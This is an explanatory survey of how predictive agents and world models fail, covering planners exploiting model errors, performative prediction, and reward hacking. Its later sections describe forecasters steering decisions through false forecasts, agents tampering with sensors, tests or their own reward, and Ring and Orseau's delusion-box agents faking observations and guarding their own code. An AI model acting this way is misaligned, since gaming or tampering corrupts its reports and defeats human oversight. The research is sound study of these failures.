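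Matching features is useful only if similar features mean similar situations. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) found that for some earlier models, even features computed from the real image after each movement were a weak guide to the arm's distance from its goal. Those features involved no prediction, so even a perfect predictor would not have solved the problem.

### How far predictions and outcomes diverge

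Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how well a robot's plans work as it searches for longer. Using three published world models, they carried out the current best plan in simulation after every round of the search. In a task called Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the plans solved 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard 30 rounds.

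They compare the failed plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a network confidently give the wrong answer. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that a plan had solved at some point in the search.

Tian and colleagues traced these failures to a mistake in the training data. Each unit of action moved the agent two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model therefore predicted that an action would move the agent half as far as it did, just as the lamp agent at first underestimated its lamp. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

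Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

The model's own predictions were almost no help in identifying plans that would fail. When one failed plan and one successful plan are picked at random, guessing ranks them correctly 50% of the time. The predicted cost ranked them correctly 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Most of the failed plans also ended in a predicted state that looked as realistic as a real image.

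Checking the real outcome helped much more. On Wall, the agent solved 88% of problems when each search stopped after 10 rounds and it could make a second plan from wherever the first had left it.

Gradient-based planning appears to be more vulnerable than sampling many plans. The robot calculates how a small change in each action would alter the predicted cost, then adjusts all the actions to lower it. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found that in a maze task this method lowered the predicted distance to the goal but not the true distance, while the cross-entropy method lowered both. Tian and colleagues also found no such failures with the cross-entropy method on that maze, using the same world model, so its good result there did not guarantee that it would be safe on Wall.

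Models that generate video often predict better outcomes than actually occur. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted and true success rates for four robot policies on three two-armed tasks. An ordinary world model tended to show failed grasps as successes, and its predicted success rates were wrong by 12.9 percentage points on average. Extra training to make the model follow the robot's actions more faithfully reduced the average error to 7.1 points.

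A controller can fail even when its prediction is accurate. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot policy that predicts video along with its actions. In one failure, the policy correctly predicted that its blocks would end up in the wrong order. In unfamiliar scenes, however, success depended much more on whether the predictions were accurate.

### Fresh data and adversarial training

The obvious fix is to carry out the robot's plans, record what happens and train the model on the results. Agrawal and colleagues tried this for the gradient method, using a simulator to supply the true outcomes. They compared it with adversarial training, which needs no simulator. Adversarial training makes the small changes to the features and actions in each training example that most increase the model's error, then trains the model to predict the original outcome despite these changes.

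| Task | Gradient method, original model | After fresh data | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Pushing a block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |

Fresh data helped only in the maze. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that much of the problem was that the predicted cost varied erratically with even tiny changes in the actions, which could create false low points where the gradient method got stuck. Adversarial training smoothed these out by teaching the model that small changes in an action should not matter much. That is only approximately true, and training with changes that were too large made performance worse.

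Fresh data may matter more when a robot's behaviour changes during training. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies by reinforcement learning inside a video model. As a policy improves, the video model has to predict the results of unfamiliar actions. Small errors also build up because the model predicts new images from ones it has already generated.

Jiang and colleagues therefore started many of the practice runs near critical moments, such as a grasp, so that the model had less to predict. Halfway through, they recorded new attempts by the improved policy and retrained the video model on them. The average success rate on a set of simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method that kept its video model fixed. On one real robot arm it rose from 51% to 80%, and on another from 16% to 29%.

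Jiang and colleagues also used a better video model, so fresh data does not explain the whole difference. *HaWMPO* (2026) tested a version of their method without the retraining, and average success on three groups of simulated tasks still rose by about 12 percentage points.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A robot can also avoid plans that its model knows little about. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained five prediction networks for a four-legged robot and used the variance of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. During training inside the model, the robot's reward was

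adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the robot can choose among three ways of behaving, one of which works only because of an error in the model:

| Behaviour | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Adjusted, λ = 0.25 | Adjusted, λ = 1 | Adjusted, λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glide without moving its legs | 15 | 14 | 11.5 | 1 | −20 |
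| Walk | 10 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Stand still | 3 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The robot learns to glide when the penalty is small, but gliding fails outside the model. It walks when the penalty is medium and stands still when the penalty is large.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, when λ was 0.5 or less, the robot earned high rewards inside the model but collided with things or failed to walk outside it. When λ was 2 or more, the robot often stood in place or made only small movements. A value of 1 worked well. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated part of the experiment and found that stronger penalties reduced both the uncertainty and the predicted reward.

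The robot that stood in place shows dark-room behaviour caused by a safety measure. The penalty makes familiar situations more attractive, which stops the robot from exploiting errors in its model. A penalty that is too large outweighs the reward for walking. The right size depends on the task, and finding it requires tests outside the model.

Measuring disagreement can also miss errors, because networks trained on the same faulty data may make the same mistake. This may be why a disagreement penalty only partly solved the problem on Wall, where Tian and colleagues compared several fixes.

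| Repair | Problems solved on Wall |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Correct the position data and retrain | 82% |

The round-trip check is Tian and colleagues' own method. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total movement between them. If the planned actions add up to a different movement, the plan receives a penalty. The network estimates only the total because each prediction covers five actions, and moving three units and then one leads to the same place as moving one and then three.

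The check improved all seven combinations that had the problem, though two of the gains could be due to chance. It did not significantly improve the others, and the success rate of one fell from 67% to 52%. Correcting the data worked best on Wall, but only because the researchers had found out what was wrong with it. Further training on the uncorrected data barely helped.

### Features that never change

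A network that predicts its own features can eliminate its prediction error simply by making the features constant. Suppose the bedroom machine converts every thermometer reading to the number 7 before predicting it. It then predicts 7 every time and has no prediction error. It also converts the target of 21 degrees to 7, so the motor error is zero as well, even if the room is at 9 degrees. The error bound still holds, but only for features that no longer depend on the temperature.

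Galtier's network can't fail this way, because it predicts the input itself and has no control over how the input is represented. The failure can occur when the same training process adjusts both the predictor and the encoder, the network that produces the features. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) explain in *LeWorldModel* that minimising prediction error alone then leads to constant features.

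One remedy is to train the encoder first and then freeze it, as *V-JEPA 2* does for its robots. The predictor then has to match features it can't change, but the encoder can't learn anything new that the task requires. Other methods use a slowly changing copy of the encoder to compute the features the predictor has to match. This often works, though researchers don't fully understand why.

Maes and colleagues train everything together and add a penalty:

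loss = prediction error + 0.1 × departure from a bell curve

The program projects a batch of features onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution of values along each direction is from a standard normal distribution. Constant features have no spread in any direction, so they receive a large penalty.

In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead require that another network can work out the robot's action from the features before and after it, which is impossible if the features never change. This also favours features that are relevant to control, whereas features that fit a bell curve could describe something irrelevant, such as the wallpaper. Liu and colleagues also trained the features to reflect the robot's physical position and motion, and their robot solved between 87% and 100%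 of problems on three of four tasks.

Preventing constant features does not stop a search from exploiting the predictor. Tian and colleagues tested three models, including the one by Maes and colleagues. On a task with a two-jointed arm, the final plan failed on 47% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

A predictor can also mislead an agent even when all its probabilities are correct for the data it learned from. A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a series. If the series contains an expert's actions, the model can act by doing what it predicts the expert would do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to show how this can go wrong. In the game, one box contains a prize and the other a frog.

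The expert knows which of two boxes holds the prize and always opens that one. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew. Because every opened box in the records contains the prize, the model predicts a prize with certainty when it has to play, even though it picks a box at random and its real chance is one half.

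The model has treated its own choice as evidence. When an expert opens box 1, an observer can infer that the prize is there, but the model's random choice reveals nothing about the prize. Ortega and colleagues express the difference with an operator called *do*, which marks an action that the agent chose for itself:

P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

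When a model mistakes its own choices for an expert's, the error is called a delusion, and it can grow. Suppose the expert picks the box with the prize 90% of the time, and the model points to box 1 twice without looking inside. If the model starts with even odds that the prize is in box 1 and counts both choices as the expert's, it ends up with odds of 81 to 1.

The same mistake can occur when someone asks a sequence model for a particular outcome. Suppose the model was trained on records of people who either accepted £60 or bet on a coin toss that paid £100 or nothing. Everyone who received £100 had placed the bet. If a user asks for £100, the model bets and predicts that it will win, treating the request as evidence of how the coin will land. The predicted outcome matches the target, so the motor error is zero, but the model earns £50 on average, less than the £60 it could have had for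 certain.

More records of the same kind would not help, because they would show the same pattern. The agent should learn only from the effects of its own actions. In the box game, it can guess where the prize is, act as the expert would if the guess were true, and change its beliefs only after seeing what is inside. Ortega and colleagues report that under broad conditions, an agent that does this over many rounds comes to act like the expert.

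The problem also disappears if the model's observations include whatever the expert used to decide. If the records had included the location of the prize, the model would have learned to open the box that contains it. In many practical tasks, the observations are detailed enough to reveal most of what the expert knew, which limits the harm.

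## Predictors that influence what they predict

In the box game, the model's wrong forecast didn't move the prize, but many real forecasts affect what they predict. When a traffic app predicts a jam on the ring road, some drivers take another route. A predictor's error can therefore fall without any improvement in forecasting, if its forecasts make the world easier to predict. Whether training encourages this depends on how it uses data the predictor has influenced.

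### Performative prediction and stable points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. They write D(θ) for the data that result when people act on a model with settings θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it helps to produce:

performative risk of θ = average error of θ on data from D(θ)

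When a model influences the data it predicts, it is at a stable point if no other model would have a lower average error on the resulting data. Retraining it on those data would therefore change nothing.

One of their examples is a bank that charges more interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a bank lends £100 each to 100 people. It charges 10% interest if its model predicts that fewer than 10% of them will default, and 30% otherwise. Five people default at the lower rate and 20 at the higher rate, and defaulters repay nothing.

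| Predicted defaults | Interest rate | Actual defaults | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5% | £450 |
| 20% | 30% | 20% | £400 |

Both forecasts are exactly right, so both are stable points. But under the 20% forecast, borrowers pay three times as much interest, four times as many of them default, and even the bank earns less.

If the bank's first model predicts a 12% default rate, the bank charges 30% interest and 20 people default. Retraining raises the forecast to 20%, where it stays. The bank never lends at 10%, so it never sees how few people would default at that rate, much as the bacterium that kept tumbling never learned what running would do. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

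Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the error function is well behaved enough and small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. The bank example breaks the second condition because the interest rate jumps when the forecast reaches 10%. They also prove that, under similar conditions, stable points lie near the model with the lowest performative risk. The distance depends on the problem. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) refers to a case where retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

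### Past data as given, or credit for influence

Each time the bank retrains, it looks for the forecast that best fits the defaults already on record. Galtier's greedy update also treats past data as fixed. This kind of training can leave the bank at a bad stable point, but it doesn't reward a forecast for its effect on later defaults.

Suppose the bank instead tried different forecasts, waited to see who defaulted, and kept the forecast with the lowest error. An accurate forecast of *p* has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.16 at 20%. The bank would choose 5%, which happens to be better for everyone. But if the higher interest rate caused 98 of the 100 borrowers to default, a forecast of 98% would have an error of only 0.0196. The bank would then choose 98%, even though that forecast leads almost every borrower to default.

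Giving a predictor credit for its influence can also reward exaggeration. In a version of another example by Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's chance of landing heads depends on the forecast *p*:

chance of heads = 0.6 + 0.2p

Retraining leads to a forecast of 75%, which is accurate and has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% raises the chance of heads to only 76.7%, so it is nearly 7 percentage points too high, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the forecast's inaccuracy increases it.

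In a computer program, the two kinds of training can differ by a single instruction. When the program calculates how a small change in the forecast would affect the score, it can either include the forecast's effect on the outcome or treat the outcome as fixed. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that treating the outcome as fixed leads to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions. If several forecasts would be accurate, which one training reaches depends on details such as where it started, not on which would score best. However, *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* warns that a system searching for a forecast that will come true may still affect the world in harmful ways.

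### Tests for hidden incentives

Designers may wrongly think that no part of their training takes a predictor's influence into account. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) developed two simple tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it did not exist.

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B. Both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly zero on the next step. The learner can therefore make A easier to predict by first making a worse forecast for B.

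In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the reward on the next step by a full point. Training is supposed to count only the immediate reward, so the agent should always defect. Krueger and colleagues count frequent cooperation as a failure, because it means the agent is responding to an incentive that training was supposed to hide.

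With ordinary training, learners almost always passed both tests. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still adjusted itself using only its immediate results. But by the time the program compared them, some had already made their own problems easier, so the program was more likely to copy them. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

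Learners sometimes failed even when the program compared them after every step, which left no time for cooperation to bring later rewards before the next comparison. Krueger and colleagues suggest the reason is that an agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation tends to coincide with higher rewards. They found the same problem when they used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings, without a population of learners. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Like the model in the box game, it had learned a correlation involving its own behaviour as if it were an effect of its current choice.

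To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so a learner that made its environment easier helped the next learner there instead of itself. This brought failures close to the level of ordinary training in both tests, although agents in some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news website, where a network predicted which type of article each visitor would click on. Seeing an article at the top of the page made visitors more interested in its topic, and visitors who disliked the top articles came back less often. With population-based training, the predictions became accurate sooner, but the visitors' interests and the mix of visitors also changed faster. Krueger and colleagues built these changes into the simulation, so the result shows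 that a training method can speed up such changes, but it doesn't show that real news websites work this way.

None of this requires intent. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma is a single adjustable number that sets how often it defects. It can't plan ahead, but selection alone made it behave as though it cared about the future.

### Why accuracy scores favour near-certain outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues consider an expert, human or AI, who knows how each possible forecast would affect the outcome and chooses the one with the highest expected score. They assume a strictly proper scoring rule, under which experts who can't influence the outcome get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Squared error and the logarithmic score, which is surprise with the sign reversed, are both strictly proper.

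An honest expert scores better on some questions than on others. An accurate forecast of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25 and an average surprise of 1 bit. At 99%, these fall to about 0.01 and 0.08 bits. More generally, under any proper scoring rule, an honest expert's expected score is a convex function of the probabilities, so it is highest when one outcome is certain. This is harmless if the expert has no influence on the outcome, but an expert with influence can get a better score by making one outcome nearly certain, and the score doesn't depend on whether that outcome is good or bad.

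In one of their examples, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is *p*, the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. With repeated retraining, however, a forecast even slightly below 60% settles at 10%, and one even slightly above 60% settles at 90%.

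An expert scored on squared error would forecast 100% rather than any of these. That forecast makes a run 94.6% likely and has an average error of 0.054, while the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an average error of 0.09. The logarithmic score has an unlimited penalty for false certainty, so the best forecast under that rule is about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely. Under both rules, the expert does best by overstating the probability of a bank run, which helps to cause one.

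Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate even though exactly one accurate forecast exists. If the forecast's influence varies smoothly and at random, an accurate forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability almost never scores best. In their simulations of 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities, on a scale where two forecasts that are certain of different outcomes are 1.41 apart.

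For questions with two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the expert's influence can choose a scoring rule that keeps this inaccuracy as small as desired. But such a rule makes accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others. The expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near two-thirds, but only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small in every situation.

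Oesterheld and colleagues assume an expert that knows about its influence and wants the best score, so these results describe what accuracy scores would reward. They do not show that existing AI systems have this aim. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) suggests several ways this aim could arise unintentionally. For example, a system might learn to compare possible forecasts by their expected scores, or developers might keep whichever models score best after deployment.

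### Forecasts for each possible decision

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that introduces social distancing only if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. If distancing always prevents a large outbreak and an outbreak always occurs without it, every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by making two forecasts, one assuming distancing and one assuming none. Both can be accurate, because the forecasts affect the number of cases only through the government's decision.

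The forecaster may still want to influence that decision. Hudson gives an example in which a decision maker wants an outcome that has a 50% chance under option 1 and a 25% chance under option 2. A forecaster rewarded by the logarithmic score would expect −1 bit for honest forecasts, because the decision maker would choose option 1. If the forecaster instead claims that option 1 has only a 20% chance, the decision maker chooses option 2, and the forecaster's honest forecast for that option raises the expected score to −0.81 bits. Nobody discovers the lie because option 1 is never tried.

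Hudson's solution is to use at least two experts and score each one on how much better it predicts than the others. Steering the decision towards a more predictable option would then help all the experts equally, so none would gain. Hudson proves that this lets the decision maker find the best option if every expert knows the true probabilities.

Hudson also trained neural networks to make such forecasts in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded them for their effect on the decision. Without competition, they became more accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, but their accuracy across all actions improved at first and then declined. The decision maker's results also stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and results continued to improve. The networks evidently learned to manipulate decisions when training rewarded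 it, but this experiment does not show that they would do so without that reward.

### Medical models that stay accurate while patients do worse

A prediction model can cause harm even if its training doesn't reward it for influencing outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. The hospital uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with good prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it could have helped.

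Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, for which the treatment makes no difference to survival. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| Treatment | Survival with slow tumours | Survival with fast tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the model | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
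| Only slow tumours, after the model | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

Accuracy rises because patients with fast-growing tumours are dying sooner. The hospital causes this harm by treating people according to their expected survival instead of how much the treatment would help them. The model has no goal of causing these deaths, and its training never rewarded them.

A higher AUC can also reflect a benefit to patients. The gap between the two groups would also have widened if nobody had received the treatment before and it helped the patients the hospital then selected. Conversely, if doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and then prevent the outcomes it predicted, its AUC may fall. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a hospital might then abandon a useful model.

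Another measure, calibration, would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, at least at first. If a model is calibrated, half of the patients it gives a 50% chance of survival do survive. After the change in treatment, only 30% of the patients with that forecast survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, if the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Worse calibration after deployment can therefore be a sign of either harm or benefit. But if the hospital retrains its model on the new data, the forecast for fast-growing tumours drops to 30% and the model is calibrated again. The hospital is then at a bad stable point, like the bank that charged 30% interest.

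*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model predicts that stem-cell transplant patients have less than a 10% chance of survival, a hospital might stop offering them ECMO. Fewer of them could then survive, and doctors might not notice if the treatment later improved enough to be worthwhile for them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, although this would leave less data to learn from.

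These medical examples are hypothetical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues support theirs with proofs and simulations, not patient records. They show that a model can be accurate after deployment and still be unsafe, but not how often real models cause this kind of harm.

Hospital records may not settle the matter either. When doctors stop treating a patient because of a poor prognosis, the patient's death matches the prediction whether or not treatment would have worked. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) therefore distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Records may also not show whether a doctor used the model. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) adds that even when a treatment matches the model's recommendation, the doctor might have chosen it anyway. Van Amsterdam and colleagues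 recommend giving the model to a randomly chosen group of clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

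## How these failures differ from reward hacking

In the radiotherapy example, the model's accuracy rose because patients were dying sooner. This resembles reward hacking because a measured score improved while the outcome people cared about got worse. An agent that sits in the dark and predicts perfectly also seems to be a case of it. Deciding whether either one is reward hacking requires an exact definition.

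### Proxy reward and true reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two rewards. The proxy reward is the signal that training tries to increase, and the true reward measures what the designers want. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Here J is the average total reward a policy earns, where later rewards may count for less. Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but leaves the designers worse off.

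Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at one point. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning just the attic gives it a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms gives it a proxy score of 0 and a true score of 2. These rewards are hackable because the robot can raise its proxy score while lowering its true score. If the robot gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no set of clean rooms has a higher proxy score but a lower true score than another.

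The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, earns an average of 0.5 by both measures. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on 40% of days earns 0.4 by the proxy but 1.4 by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any random policy, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same score.

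Almost every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable, but training may never find the harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments with nine deliberately imperfect rewards, of which five led to reward hacking. Reward hacking happens when a search for more proxy reward leads to less true reward. The radiotherapy example doesn't meet this condition, because no search for accuracy led to the change in treatment.

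The definition is also symmetric, so it still holds if the two rewards swap roles. The mathematics can't determine which reward matters, so a case counts as reward hacking only if someone wants something other than the proxy.

### Misspecified rewards and tampered sensors

Suppose the bedroom machine earns a point for every minute the thermometer reads between 20 and 22 degrees. It might keep the room at 21 but make the air so dry that the owner wakes with a sore throat. The reading is correct, but the reward is misspecified because it leaves out something the owner cares about. Alternatively, it might warm the thermometer with a small bulb while the room stays at 9 degrees. This is sensor tampering, which means controlling the measurement of an outcome instead of the outcome.

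*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. The paper distinguishes this from tampering with the reward function, the calculation that turns observations into a reward. The bedroom machine would tamper with its reward function if it edited its own program to award points at any temperature.

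*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) treats tampering as a kind of reward hacking that needs a separate fix. A better reward can fix a misspecification, but tampering calls for a design in which the agent can't influence the reward measurement. The paper calls tampering "wireheading", a term that comes from 1954 experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their own brains through electrodes instead of seeking food.

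Skalse and colleagues also count tampering as a special case, but they consider the boundary imprecise. A reward could in principle penalize tampering if it depended on a description of the world that included the tampering. For example, the bedroom machine could lose points whenever a bulb was near the thermometer. The original reward would then look misspecified because it lacked this penalty.

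For large models, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort reward hacking by what the model exploits:

- superficial features that tend to score well, such as length or a deferential tone
- shortcuts that a checker can't distinguish from real work, such as invented reasoning that ends in the right answer
- the blind spots of the judge
- the surroundings, for example by rewriting the tests that a program has to pass

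Tampering with tests or sensors belongs to the last group, and the language models that raised an entropy reward by repeating themselves belong to the first.

An agent doesn't have to tamper with anything to disappoint its designers. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, only some of which the evaluation measures. The agent gives each quality a weight:

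measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

Here *w* is the quality's value to the designer, *r* is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose two qualities both have *w* = 1, but the evaluation measures only one of them, so *r* is 1 for that quality and 0 for the other. If λ is 0.5 and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the designer would want an even split, but the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality.

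Wang and Huang prove that some distortion of this kind is inevitable under their assumptions. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will go on to degrade the evaluation itself. The theorem requires at least one valuable quality that the evaluation misses, so it does not apply to a thermostat if its thermometer is accurate and its owner cares only about temperature.

### The delusion box

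In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. The box changes each observation from the world according to a program the agent has chosen, then passes the result to the agent. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would use the box.

- A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of each observation. It sets the box to report the maximum reward at every step.
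- A goal-seeking agent wants to observe a certain result as soon as possible. It has the box produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- A prediction-seeking agent earns a point for each correct prediction. It has the box produce something predictable and blocks out the world.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many of its theories as possible. It has little to learn from observations it wrote itself, so it does not use the box consistently.

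The agents don't need to be certain that the box exists to use it. If the reinforcement-learning agent would earn an average reward of *r* without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will use the box if it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box's existence. With an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. A much lower probability is enough for the goal-seeking agent, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If the goal takes ten steps to reach and three to fake, the agent will use the box at any probability above 1/128.

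*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, though Ring and Orseau write them formally.

The prediction-seeking agent has used the box to build its own dark room, which shows how similar the two failures can be. But an agent in an ordinary dark room isn't deceived, since the room really is dark. That agent has changed what there is to observe, whereas the agent with the box has made its observations independent of the world.

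A tampering agent may also be much more active than one in a dark room. Ring and Orseau consider what happens if the environment can alter an agent's code. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because it can keep its reward at the maximum for as long as it survives. It only needs to fake the reward, so it can still watch for danger. The goal-seeking agent generally has to replace all its observations, so it might look for a safe place or eliminate threats before using the box.

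One proposed fix is to define an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. The bedroom machine would then aim for a warm room, and its model would predict that warming the thermometer leaves the room cold. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that this requires an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and more serious accidents, such as using a pistol as a hair dryer. This underestimates the difficulty, because the robots that exploited their world models did so through errors too small to matter in most ordinary use.

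### Is dark-room behaviour reward hacking?

Dark-room behaviour is reward hacking only if the agent has a proxy reward, someone has a separate goal for the agent, and staying in the dark raises the reward while working against that goal.

In an animal, it is hard to find a goal separate from keeping surprise low. Nobody designed a bat or gave it survival as a goal for which low surprise could be a proxy, and a dark cave suits it well. Natural selection favours some behaviours over others but has no goals. People, however, can hold a separate goal themselves. A student who wants to finish a degree but spends the term in bed, where nothing unexpected happens, is sacrificing their own goal for comfort.

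Whether a surprise-minimising agent's failure counts as reward hacking depends on whose goal is used to judge it. Sajid and colleagues emphasise that in active inference, whether a state is rewarding depends on the agent, not the environment. By that standard, their agent that came to prefer the hole in the frozen lake acted correctly. A designer who wanted the frisbee could call it reward hacking, because the agent satisfied its learned preferences by failing the task. The agent that stood still in a maze is similar because the researchers counted points for reaching the goal but didn't train the agent on them.

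When the language models collapsed in the household game, the training method failed to increase its own reward. The models ended up predicting perfectly and finishing almost no chores. A finished chore earned far more than predictions could, so the proxy (total reward) fell along with the true goal (success rate). The collapse counts as reward hacking only if the proxy is prediction accuracy alone.

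A language model rewarded for agreeing with itself fits the definition of reward hacking better. In the example where 15 displaced the correct answer, 12, the average reward rose from 0.5 to 0.999 as the model almost stopped answering 12. The fit is imperfect because Skalse and colleagues assume a fixed reward function, whereas here the reward depends on which answer the model gives most often. This also isn't dark-room behaviour in the usual sense, since the model can't choose which problems it receives.

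A target-matching controller also has a proxy, the distance between its input and the target. If the sensor is accurate and the target is all the designer wants, reducing that distance doesn't sacrifice a separate goal. In Galtier's diverging environment, the input followed the target while the hidden neurons grew without limit. The target was misspecified if the designer also cared about those neurons; otherwise, the controller succeeded.

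Exploiting a world model also differs from reward hacking. A robot with a flawed model predicts that its plan will reach the target, but misses when it carries the plan out. A reward-hacking agent receives the reward it was seeking, so its observations give it no reason to change its behavior.

### A lamp with a covered sensor

The lamp with a dial gives 2*a* units of light when the agent turns the dial to *a*, and the target is 4 units. Suppose the agent can also press a button that covers the light sensor and makes it read 4 units, whatever the lamp's output.

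An agent that has learned both effects can match the target in two ways. It can turn the dial to 2, which gives 4 units of light, or it can leave the lamp off and press the button. Either way, it predicts 4 and the sensor reads 4, so the prediction error and the motor error are zero. Galtier's error bound still guarantees that the input equals the target, but when the agent presses the button, the input no longer depends on the light.

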